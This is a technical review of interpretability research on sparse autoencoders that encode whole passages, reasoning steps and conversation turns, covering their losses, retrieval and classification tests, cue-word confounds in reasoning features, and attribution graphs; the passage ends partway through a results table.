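A turn-averaged SAE covers more text than a per-token SAE, but both learn to reconstruct their own input. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues train SAEs on passages, including some that use the code for one passage to predict the average activation of the passage next to it. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but word it differently, so a code that predicts the neighbour well should contain the subject and leave out much of the wording.

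### Three targets for one code

Let A and B be adjacent passages from one document, with average activations $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$. All three designs pass $\bar{x}_A$ through an ordinary SAE encoder, which gives the code $f_A$.

The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs A's own average, as the SAE of Der and colleagues does for a turn. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts B's average from A's code. Apart from scaling and a small term against unused features, the losses are

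$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mean}} = \lVert \bar{x}_A - W_{\mathrm{dec}} f_A - b_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cross}} = \lVert \bar{x}_B - W_{\mathrm{dec}} f_A - b_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_2^2.$$

Training also uses each pair in reverse, predicting A from B. The input doesn't indicate which passage came first, so a Cross-Chunk feature can represent what tends to be nearby but not what tends to come next.

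The Joint-Chunk SAE does both tasks with one code. The whole code reconstructs A, and the first half of the dictionary also has to predict B:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_A - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{self}} \rVert_2^2}{c_{\mathrm{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_B - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{partner}} \rVert_2^2}{c_{\mathrm{partner}}}\right].$$

The constants $c_{\mathrm{self}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{partner}}$ are the errors from always guessing the overall average, and they put the two tasks on the same scale. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.25, so reconstruction has a weight of 0.8 and prediction has a weight of 0.2.

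The language model processes A and B separately, each as if it were the start of a text. If it read them together, attention would carry information from A into the activations of B, and an SAE could score well by predicting that information.

Wang and colleagues used activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which have 4,096 numbers each. Every SAE had 65,536 features, with 128 active on average. The training text was a billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection, cut into 2.5 million pairs of passages. Each passage had 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens, and the pairs covered every combination of lengths. The per-token baselines, a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, trained on the same text but had far more examples, a billion activations compared with about five million averages for the passage SAEs.

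### What a neighbour can reveal

Suppose passage A has a component of 3 for volcanoes and a component of 4 for an unusual list of dates, and the SAE may use only one feature. Mean-Chunk keeps the dates, because dropping them would leave a squared error of 16, while dropping the volcanoes would leave only 9. Now suppose the volcano component usually carries over to the next passage, B, and the dates don't. Cross-Chunk keeps the volcanoes instead, because the dates don't help predict B.

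Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, give a more general account. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of $\bar{x}_B$ over all cases with the same $\bar{x}_A$. If the two passages have nothing in common except a hidden label $y$, such as the subject, this average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_B \mid \bar{x}_A] = \sum_y P(y \mid \bar{x}_A)\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{x}_B \mid y].$$

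Passage A therefore affects the prediction only through the probability of each subject. For example, a passage about ash might have an 80% chance of coming from a text on volcanoes and a 20% chance of coming from one on forest fires. If the neighbours average (5, 0) in volcano texts and (0, 5) in forest fire texts, the best prediction is 0.8 × (5, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (4, 1). A simple classifier can recover the probabilities from these two numbers.

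Lee and colleagues apply this to documents whose words come independently from a mixture of topics. A model first learns to predict one half of a document from the other. The number of labelled examples that a linear model then needs grows with the number of topics rather than the size of the vocabulary. *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models* (2020) uses a related task, in which a classifier learns to distinguish two halves of the same document from halves of different documents.

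In real text, neighbouring passages usually share an author, language, layout and tone as well as a subject, and they repeat names and technical terms. All of these help predict the neighbour, so Cross-Chunk's objective favours keeping them. The objective removes wording specific to one passage, but not a character's name that appears on every page.

It also removes content specific to one passage, which is a more serious drawback. If one paragraph of a long report contains a false claim and the surrounding paragraphs continue as normal, a feature for false claims won't help predict those paragraphs. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) makes the same objection to methods that learn from two views of one input, such as two crops of a photograph. A task may need information that is in only one view, and a representation that keeps only what the views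 share will lose it.

The distance between the passages affects how much they share. According to *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), the representation lacks information that the task needs if the pair shares too little, and includes irrelevant detail if the pair shares too much. Passages several pages apart might share only the broad subject, whereas adjacent ones also share the current scene or argument. Wang and colleagues trained only on adjacent passages, so their results don't show how much the distance matters.

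### Scoring a prediction that cannot be perfect

The Joint-Chunk SAE explains 92.6% of the variance of a passage's own average and 67.0% of the variance of its neighbour's. No predictor could reach 100% on the neighbour, because some of its content can't be predicted from the first passage. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network with no sparsity limit on the same task as a reference, and it explained 67.7%. They divide the SAE's figure by the reference's, which gives Joint-Chunk a score of 99%. For reconstruction, the reference is a perfect copy, which explains 100% of the variance, so the score stays at 92.6%.

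Without this adjustment, an SAE that predicts neighbours would look much worse than one that reconstructs its input, even if it did its own task almost as well as possible. But the reference isn't an upper limit, because it trained for only two passes over the data and received only the average of A. A network that read A token by token might predict B better, which would lower the SAE's relative score.

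The combined score can also be misleading. When the team raised $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 1.5, explained variance fell from 92.6% to 89.7% for the passage itself and from 67.0% to 66.2% for the neighbour. Yet the combined relative score rose slightly, from 0.9355 to 0.9378, because it then gave more weight to the task on which the SAE was already close to its reference.

### Features that describe whole passages

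Good reconstruction doesn't show what the features are about. In a random sample of 1,000 features from each dictionary, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features and 17.2% of BatchTopK features were high-level. A feature counted as high-level if one concept or function explained at least six of the ten texts shown to the judge and no rule about surface form alone explained the pattern. Surface form included fixed phrases, punctuation, markup and named entities.

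Allowing for sampling error with 1,000 features each, the true shares are roughly 32% to 38% and 15% to 20%, so the difference is clear. The Temporal SAE reached 16.8%, so rewarding features for staying the same on neighbouring tokens evidently didn't raise the share. Joint-Chunk SAEs with larger values of $\alpha$ scored between 29.5% and 34.4%, so adding the second task did little harm.

The test favours features that are visible across a whole text. The judge wasn't given activation strengths, so it presumably couldn't identify which word activated a per-token feature. A feature for the moment when a speaker changes their mind might be active on one word in each of ten texts about different subjects, and the judge could easily conclude that the texts had nothing in common. The census therefore shows that Mean-Chunk has more features that describe passages, but it is weaker evidence that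 per-token SAEs have fewer meaningful features overall. About two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features also failed the test.

### Persistence and use of the dictionary

Cross-Chunk features should tend to remain active from one passage to the next. Wang and colleagues measured this with persistence lift. For feature $j$,

$$\text{lift}_j = P_{\text{same}}(j \text{ active in both}) - P_{\text{shuffled}}(j \text{ active in both}),$$

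where the first probability is for adjacent passages and the second for passages of the same lengths from different documents. They then averaged over features. If a feature is active in 10% of passages, and is active in the next passage half of the time when it is active in the current one, the lift is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

Cross-Chunk had the highest average lift. The measure favours common features, since a feature active in 0.1% of passages can't score above 0.001 even if it always persists. But a pooled per-token code usually has many more active features per passage, so this bias probably doesn't explain why Cross-Chunk came first. The training objective is a better explanation, because a Cross-Chunk feature lowers the loss only if it helps to predict the neighbouring passage. The test therefore largely confirms that training worked.

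Dictionary utilization measures how evenly activity is spread over the features. If $p_j$ is feature $j$'s share of the total strength across many passages, and $n$ features are in use, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big).$$

A dictionary with four equally active features would score 100%. If one of the four had 97% of the total activity and the others had 1% each, the score would be about 30%. Cross-Chunk scored 32.5%, more than five times BatchTopK's score, so BatchTopK scored below 6.5%. In every dictionary, fewer than 0.025% of features had gone ten million tokens without activating, so unused features can't explain the gap. Most of BatchTopK's activity must come from a small part of its dictionary.

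### Finding another passage from the same document

The retrieval test gives each SAE a passage and 749 candidates. One candidate comes from the same document, and the other 748 match that candidate's length but come from other documents. The program ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity of their codes to the passage's code. Cross-Chunk placed the correct candidate in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE and 0.7% for random guessing.

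Recognizing the kind of document wouldn't be enough for such a score. Suppose a tenth of the wrong candidates were the same kind of document as the query, such as computer code or legal opinions. Ruling out the rest would leave about 75 wrong candidates, and five random choices from those left would include the right passage about 7% of the time.

To make word matching less useful, Wang and colleagues required that the words found in both passages make up at most 10% of all the different words in the pair. Two passages with 100 different words each can share up to 18, including words like "the". The limit is much weaker when one passage is much longer than the other. If a short passage has 20 different words and a long one has 250, all 20 could appear in the long one and the overlap would still be only 8%. In one published example about volcanic activity, the two passages share no content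 words. A breakdown of overlap by passage length would show how typical this is.

A larger concern is that the test closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training. Search engineers have for years trained retrievers on pairs of passages from the same document. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021), which introduced the Contriever model, trains the model to match two random spans of a document. *AugTriever* (2022) lists several similar methods, including one that uses neighbouring pieces of text. Cross-Chunk's loss has no wrong candidates and never compares two codes, so its training task isn't identical to the test, but both reward much the same information. A lead of 13 points over SAEs that never trained on pairs of passages is therefore not very surprising.

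The natural comparison would be with a dense model trained on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues already had one, their reference predictor, but used it only to judge fidelity. Ranking passages by its predictions would show how much of the gain comes from the prediction target and how much, if any, comes from the code being sparse.

The program compares the pooled per-token codes by cosine similarity, which may also have worsened their results because it gives every feature the same importance. Suppose a generic feature has a strength of 10 in every passage and each subject has its own feature with a strength of 2. Two passages on the same subject have a similarity of 1, and two on different subjects have 100/104, or 0.96. Small variations in the generic feature or in other features could easily make the second pair score higher than the first. Without the generic feature, the similarities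 would be 1 and 0.

BatchTopK's low utilization suggests that a few features dominate its codes in this way. Clavié and colleagues found that their pooled codes worked far better when BM25 gave rare features more weight. They also tried deleting the most active features from the index. Removing the top 1% lowered the search score only from 0.410 to 0.405, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 0.376. The most common features evidently added little, although BM25 had already reduced their influence. Giving rare features more weight would probably help the per-token SAEs more than Cross-Chunk, whose activity is already more evenly spread.

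The retrieval test also puts the Temporal SAE at a disadvantage by comparing its whole code rather than only its high-level group. A stronger baseline would use only the high-level group of the variant that Bhalla and colleagues trained with more distant partner tokens, because that variant was much better at identifying a token's source text.

Wang and colleagues checked the effect of pooling only in their reasoning tests, where they rescored the per-token features over 128-token passages. This doesn't settle the question for retrieval, so some of the 13-point gap may come from the scoring, though it would be surprising if all of it did.

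### Sorting scientific papers

Classification is a more independent test, because nothing in Cross-Chunk's training connects two different papers from the same field. Wang and colleagues took papers from eight fields on the preprint site arXiv and encoded up to 512 tokens of each. They trained a linear probe to predict the field from the code, then tested it on papers first submitted in 2023 or later. Cross-Chunk was the most accurate, at 82.9%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The Pile dates from 2020, so the dictionaries had not seen these papers, although the language model may have.

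Cross-Chunk also led when labels were scarce. The team trained probes on between 1 and 256 papers per field and averaged their accuracy over this range, giving each doubling equal weight. The theory of Lee and colleagues predicts an advantage with few labels for a representation that mainly contains what neighbouring passages share.

Comparing the codes without trained probes helps separate the effect of the target from the effect of averaging. The team reduced the codes to 50 dimensions without using the labels. For each paper, they measured what share of ten nearby papers came from the same field. They also classified each later paper by a majority vote of its ten nearest earlier papers.

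| SAE | Nearby papers from the same field | Later papers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, pooled | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal, pooled | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

Mean-Chunk is no more accurate than the pooled BatchTopK codes, although it uses far fewer active features per paper. Averaging before encoding therefore seems to add nothing to accuracy here, and the gain appears only when the target changes to the neighbouring passage. In the census, however, Mean-Chunk found twice as many high-level features as BatchTopK while keeping the ordinary target. Mean-Chunk was also the stronger design for detecting backtracking and for steering, tasks that may depend more on what is particular to a passage.

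Cross-Chunk's gain varies by field. Its share of nearby papers from the same field was higher than the best alternative's by 9.7 percentage points for quantitative biology and 3.9 points for quantitative finance, but the per-token SAEs did better for economics and mathematics. On another measure, which compares each paper's average distance to its own field with its distance to the nearest other field, the Temporal SAE scored 0.102 and Cross-Chunk 0.100. Wang and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the papers and features they tested, not from repeated training runs, so retraining the SAEs could easily change a gap that small.

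## Features for steps of reasoning

A step of written reasoning often makes a recognisable move, such as backtracking, in which the model gives up one plan and tries another. Models often write "wait" or "alternatively" when they backtrack, so a feature that only detects those words can look like a feature for backtracking. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sentences. A backtracking feature should be active on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which backtracks without the word "wait", and inactive on "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the word but doesn't backtrack.

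### Encoding what a step adds

Most steps of reasoning repeat material from the question or earlier steps. In "Of the 12 eggs, 5 broke, so 7 are left", the eggs and the numbers 12 and 5 come from the question, and only the subtraction and its result are new. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE whose code is meant to hold only the new part. Its encoder and decoder both read the question and the earlier steps, so the code doesn't need to repeat information that the decoder can get from them.

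The encoder is a small language model. It reads the context $C_k$ (the question and the earlier steps) and then the step $s_k$. A single layer turns its last hidden vector $h_k$ into the code:

$$h_k = \mathcal{E}(C_k, s_k)_{\mathrm{last}}, \qquad f_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_k + b).$$

The decoder, another small language model, reads $C_k$ and $f_k$ and writes out the step one token at a time. For a step with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, the loss is

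$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C_k, f_k, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) + \lambda \lVert f_k \rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the decoder gives the step's actual tokens a high probability. The second is the usual sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ rises or falls during training to keep the total strength near 10. Training also adds slight noise to the code, so tiny differences in strength cannot carry information.

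Suppose a step uses one of four numbers from the question. If the decoder has the question as input, the code needs only 2 bits to identify which number the step uses. Without the question, the code needs about 10 bits to specify a number up to 1,000. The penalty discourages encoding those extra bits.

To check that the code leaves out the context, Yang and colleagues gave the decoder a code from one problem and the context of another. Language models rated how independent the resulting text was from the code's original context, and the average scores were between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. The code therefore seems to contain little of that context. However, the judges were instructed to give high scores even to nonsense if it didn't repeat the original context, so the test doesn't show that the code preserved what the step itself contributed.

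The codes are not very sparse. On average, 29% of the entries (roughly 260 features) are active per step in the version that starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 16% (roughly 320) in the one that starts from Llama-3.2-1B. That is fewer than a per-token SAE would give for all the tokens in a typical step, but still too many to read easily.

### Predicting properties of a step

Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict properties of a step from its code. They also trained probes on the codes of a per-token SAE, using either the code of the step's last token or a transformer that combines the codes of all its tokens. The steps came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and MATH-500, which is harder. In the table, "logical" means a step fits what came before, whether or not it is correct. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely first words the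 probe is choosing between.

| Input to the probe | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 | Length error in tokens, GSM8K | First-word perplexity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best constant guess) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 28.0 | 61.0 |
| Per-token SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% | 60.6% | 29.1 | 103.5 |
| Per-token SAE, all tokens | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 25.8 | 61.6 |
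| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The results for length and first word are weak evidence, although they look the most impressive. The encoder reads the finished step and the decoder has to reproduce its text, so the code must contain the first word and the approximate length to succeed at the training task.

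Correctness is a more interesting property, because the loss doesn't train the codes to capture it. The step-level codes predict it 4 to 6 percentage points better than the combined token codes on GSM8K, but the token codes are slightly ahead on MATH-500. The GSM8K labels are more reliable, since a program checked the calculations, whereas GPT-4o-mini judged the steps for MATH-500. However, the step-level SAE for GSM8K was trained on about 385,000 examples derived from GSM8K, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the data.

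The probes also affect the scores. When the Qwen version's probe received $h_k$ instead of $f_k$, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.6% to 72.3% and its length error rose from 2.1 to 22.7 tokens. Yet a single layer computes $f_k$ from $h_k$, so $f_k$ cannot contain information that $h_k$ lacks. $f_k$ must have been easier for the probe to learn from. This could also explain some of the gap between step-level and per-token codes.

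The experiment doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it, because the encoder receives the step only after it is complete. The encoder also differs from the original language model, since training has adapted it to compress steps. An ordinary SAE decomposes the activations of a frozen model, but this one describes what a separately trained encoder can extract from the text. That encoder may still be useful for checking answers. When the team used its predictions to weight votes among 16 sampled answers, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama-3.2-1B.

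*What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) moves even further from the reasoning model's activations. It uses a separate model to embed passages of up to 400 words from the written reasoning, then applies SAEs to those embeddings. The features can show which kinds of text tend to accompany correct answers, but they don't describe the internal state of the model that wrote the text.

Superficial cues can also distinguish good reasoning from bad. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found SAE features that separated high-reward from low-reward reasoning. But a classifier based on word counts separated them too, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. Using only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer gave an AUC of 0.70. Of the good continuations, 99% had a boxed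 answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Single steps have fewer such cues than whole solutions, but a word-count baseline would make the results of Yang and colleagues easier to interpret.

### One activation for each step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, looked for reasoning behaviours in the activations of a frozen language model. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answer 500 maths questions and split each response into steps at the line breaks. They then trained an ordinary SAE with 2,048 features on the activation at the line break that ends each step.

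This is a per-token SAE applied to only one token per step. It produces far fewer codes than encoding every token and avoids the dilution from averaging, but it depends on the language model having gathered the relevant information at the line break. That is plausible, given the evidence that full stops carry summaries of their sentences, but a detail from the middle of a step could easily be missing.

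The SAE needs no labels, but to find out which features correspond to which behaviours, the team had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking or other. On a two-dimensional map of the feature directions, the features most active for reflection overlapped considerably with those most active for backtracking. Both groups were more clearly separate from the features for other steps.

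The labels may mostly follow cue words. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 each step without the ones before it, so it could identify a change of plan only from that step's wording. They also labelled the steps with a keyword list, which included "wait" and "hold on" for reflection and "alternatively" and "another approach" for backtracking. The keyword labels matched those from each language model they tried on more than 85% of steps. They take this agreement as a sign that the models' labels are reliable, but it also means that a feature for these words would match those labels well.

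The 85% agreement includes steps labeled "other", so it doesn't show that the labels are only about words. If 70% of steps were "other", two methods could reach 85% by agreeing on all of those and only half of the rest. Agreement on the reflection and backtracking steps alone would be more informative.

Zhang and colleagues also found that strengthening a direction for reflection made the model reflect more often. They took this direction from the final layer and applied it at the line breaks. If they also applied it in that layer, as the setup implies, it directly affected only the next token, which is the first word of the next step. Making "Wait" more likely there could be enough to start a reflection, even if the direction represents only that word.

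### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Many studies look for reasoning features by comparing text that contains written reasoning with text that doesn't, and keeping the features that differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to its vocabulary. By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature has to meet three conditions:

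- It is active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It doesn't respond to phrases such as "therefore" in text without reasoning.
- It stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning.

They used per-token SAEs for six open models. In each setup, they chose the 100 features whose highest strength in a 64-token excerpt differed most between reasoning traces and general web text. They found the tokens and short phrases on which each feature was strongest, then inserted a few of them into web text. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the change in the average divided by the standard deviation.

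In the main experiments, which used two Gemma 3 models and a version of DeepSeek-R1, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These percentages include effects as small as $d = 0.2$. The share with a large effect ($d \geq 0.8$) ranged from 23% to 66%.

In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, inserting tokens raised the candidate features' mean strength from 417 to 550, close to their 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. A few inserted words can therefore account for most of the difference in the mean, but much less of the difference in the median. The effects were weaker in two Gemma 2 models, where at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect and about half showed none.

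Ma and colleagues then examined features that had not responded to inserted words. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each feature detected, write text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrase reasoning traces to remove the pattern. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments met the definition, nor did any of 117 more from three other models. For example, one feature was active on instructions for tourists walking to a ruined temple because the instructions used the construction "To reach … first need to".

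Some of the counterexamples are debatable. The team counted a text about assembling a bookshelf as non-reasoning, although its narrator works out which board goes at the bottom and what to do next. A feature for planning should arguably be active on that text. One of the paraphrases consists of plain statements about machine learning in healthcare, so the paraphrasing may have removed the reasoning along with the original wording.

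The search is also hard for a feature to survive, because Gemini could make up to ten attempts, with five texts of each type per attempt, and a few successes were enough to count against a feature. It would help to know how many features for ordinary concepts, such as cooking, would survive the same search. The results are strong evidence against calling a feature a reasoning feature just because it is more active on reasoning, but they don't rule out a feature that combines wording with something deeper. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

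Separate evidence links features selected for reasoning to the format of reasoning. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing such features also severely damaged the model's ability to write formal mathematics.

### Why sparsity could favour cue words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning. They write the activation as

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

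where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between different ways of expressing the same reasoning. It is spread randomly and evenly over $k - 1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary contains all $k$ directions, which are perpendicular to one another, so it could represent the activation perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

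The penalty shrinks every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets any strength smaller than that to zero. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 3, $\lambda$ is 2, and there are 100 directions besides the cue. The cue's strength of 3 becomes 2 in the code. The rest of the activation is about as large in total, but its typical size along any one direction is only $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$, well below the threshold of 1. About 92% of codes would contain only the cue.

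More generally, if $z_2, \dots, z_k$ are the strengths of the features other than the cue, Ma and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

In the example, $u$ is 3.33, so the code keeps less than 0.1% of the squared length of the part that isn't the cue. The bound falls very quickly as the number of directions grows. The paper proves a similar result for TopK SAEs.

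The proof depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If the language model had one consistent direction for giving up a plan, the SAE could keep it as easily as the direction for "wait". The proof shows why an SAE would miss reasoning that is spread thinly over many directions, but it doesn't establish whether models represent reasoning that way. Ma and colleagues present the proof as a simplified model that motivates their experiments.

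An SAE for passages might depend less on cue words, because averaging across a passage shrinks a component present only at a single "wait" much more than a component that persists while the writer meets an obstacle and chooses another plan.

### Removing the cue words

Wang and colleagues tested this with five kinds of reasoning: backtracking, planning, explaining causes, working out the consequences of an assumption, and extending a pattern from examples. A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind, most 280 to 420 words long. The team used 400 of each to choose the best single feature from each SAE and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature flagged at most 5% of a set of ordinary documents.

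The language model then wrote two new passages for each test passage. The cue-free version kept the reasoning and the broad topic but left out the cue words. The cue-only version kept such words, along with the topic and setting, but removed the reasoning.

On the original passages, the Temporal SAE detected the most reasoning. On the cue-free backtracking passages, the Mean-Chunk SAE detected 66%, while the Temporal and BatchTopK SAEs each detected fewer than 5%. Their thresholds allow false alarms on up to 5% of ordinary documents, so the two per-token SAEs did no better than chance without the cue words. Given the sampling error with 100 passages, the true rate for Mean-Chunk is between about 56% and 75%.

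The team also averaged two rates over all five kinds of reasoning: how often a feature detected reasoning in passages without cue words, and how often it ignored passages with cue words but no reasoning. A feature that is never active scores 50%, because it ignores both kinds of passage. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE only 25.9%. So low a score means the Temporal SAE's features must often have responded to cue words alone and missed reasoning that lacked them. Three versions of the Joint-Chunk SAE scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better but still far from reliable.

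The test is harder for the per-token SAEs than for Mean-Chunk. The team identified the words that most strongly activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, removed them from the cue-free passages and put them in the cue-only ones. They did not do the same with the wording that most strongly activates the Mean-Chunk feature. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they want to find examples of reasoning that lack the obvious words. The goal is sensible, but a stricter comparison would also include a search for wording that makes the Mean-Chunk feature respond incorrectly, as Ma and colleagues did for per-token features.

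Differences in scoring probably don't explain the result. When the team averaged the token codes over 128-token passages and reset the thresholds, the share of cue-only backtracking passages that BatchTopK ignored rose by 24 percentage points, but the share of original passages it detected fell by 31 points. The Temporal SAE's results changed by no more than five points. However, the team kept the features it had already chosen, and other features might work better with averaged codes.

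It is also unclear what the Mean-Chunk feature detects. Backtracking passages describe an obstacle or new information that upsets a plan, so a feature for setbacks could detect many of them without representing the change of plan. For example, "The route is blocked, and nobody knows when it will reopen" describes a setback but no new plan. Testing the feature on passages like this would show whether it responds to the decision to try something else. The same test could be run on the temporal crosscoders, which also detected backtracking better than ordinary SAEs did.

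## Whether span features have causal effects

A feature can describe a span accurately without affecting anything the model does next. For example, a language model might represent that a message contains spelling mistakes but never use that information when it answers. To find out whether a feature affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change the feature and observe the model, or estimate what would happen if they did.

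Associations can predict causal effects very poorly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares coefficients estimated from activations with the measured effects of small interventions in four models. For the directions with the largest coefficients, the median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the size of the effect. Depending on the model, 21% to 50% of the coefficients also had the wrong sign.

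### What it means to change an average

A turn-averaged feature can't have caused the turn's first words, because the average depends on every token in the turn, including the last. No position in the model holds this average while the model is writing. A turn-averaged feature for refusal may be strong partly because the reply contains "I can't help with that". The feature then reflects the results of the decision to refuse as well as whatever led to it.

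The average could still influence later turns, because attention can combine all the positions of a finished turn. Attention multiplies each earlier activation by a matrix $W_V$ and takes a weighted sum. If all $n$ tokens of the turn have equal weight, then, leaving out normalisation,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W_V\,x_t = W_V\,\bar{x},$$

which is what the model would get by reading the average directly. So the model could use the average, but it may not. Der and colleagues cite evidence that models concentrate information about a person or place at the last token of the name. Attention that reads mainly from such tokens would compute something quite different from the average.

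Averages also differ from the activations at single positions. The normalised error of Der and colleagues' per-token SAE rose from 0.162 to 0.355 on turn averages. Their turn-averaged SAE had an error of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than reconstructing every activation as zero.

Researchers can change an average only by changing the activations that make it up, and they can do this in many ways. Suppose a turn has four tokens, and a later feature rises by 4 for each unit added along some direction at the last token but doesn't respond to additions at the other three.

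| Change to the activations | Change in the average | Change in the later feature |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 at every token | 1 | 4 |
| Add 4 at the first token | 1 | 0 |
| Add 4 at the last token | 1 | 16 |

Raising the average by 1 therefore has no single effect. Der and colleagues add the same vector at every token of the turn, which is a reasonable convention. An effect then shows that shifting the whole turn in this direction changes something later, but not that the model computes the average and acts on it.

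### Attribution graphs with one node per turn

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable network trained to imitate them, then traces individual steps of the computation. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, the nodes represent active features, input tokens, possible output tokens and errors, which are whatever the features fail to capture. Each edge estimates the direct effect of one node on another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partly reveal the steps behind an output.

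Der and colleagues adapted the library to SAEs trained at four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the model. Each node represents one feature in one turn at one layer. The ten-turn example given earlier has about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000, and roughly 600 times fewer possible edges.

For a source feature $A$ in turn $T_A$ and a target feature $B$ in turn $T_B$, the edge weight is

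$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t), \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{|T_B|}\sum_{s \in T_B}\left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_t}\right)^{\!\top} \hat{d}_B.$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ in the source layer and $h_s$ is the activation at token $s$ in the target layer. The derivative measures how a small change in $h_t$ would alter $h_s$. Multiplying by $\hat{d}_B$, the direction for $B$, keeps only the part of that change along $B$'s direction, and averaging over the target turn gives $g_t$. The product $\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t$ is the effect on $B$ of adding one unit of $A$'s direction at token $t$. The formula multiplies this effect by $\alpha_{A,t}$, the strength of $A$ at that token, and averages the result over the source turn. The two averages keep long turns from getting larger weights just for having more tokens.

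A turn-averaged feature has the same strength at every token of its turn, so the turn-averaged graph loses information about where in the turn a feature is active. Suppose one unit of feature strength has effects of 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0 at four tokens, an average of 0.1. A turn-averaged feature with a strength of 2 has an edge weight of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A per-token feature with a strength of 8 at the third token alone has the same average strength, but its edge weight is 8 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.6. If it were active only at the second token, the weight would be 0.

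The calculation also treats the text as fixed. If a feature leads the model to write a word that later changes the conversation, the derivative misses this effect, because the word is already part of the input. This omission may be serious for long conversations, where the model's earlier words shape much of what follows.

### Which paragraph of a system prompt matters

To test the graphs, Der and colleagues had Claude write a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. They treated each paragraph as a turn. Each of eight user queries targeted one paragraph. For example, a multiplication problem targeted the instruction to show all working. For each query, the team calculated the target paragraph's share of the system prompt's total attribution, then subtracted that paragraph's share for a neutral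 query.

The table shows five of the eight results. The starting shares are those for the turn-averaged SAE, and the increases are in percentage points.

| Subject of the query | Share for the neutral query | Turn-averaged | Per-token | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
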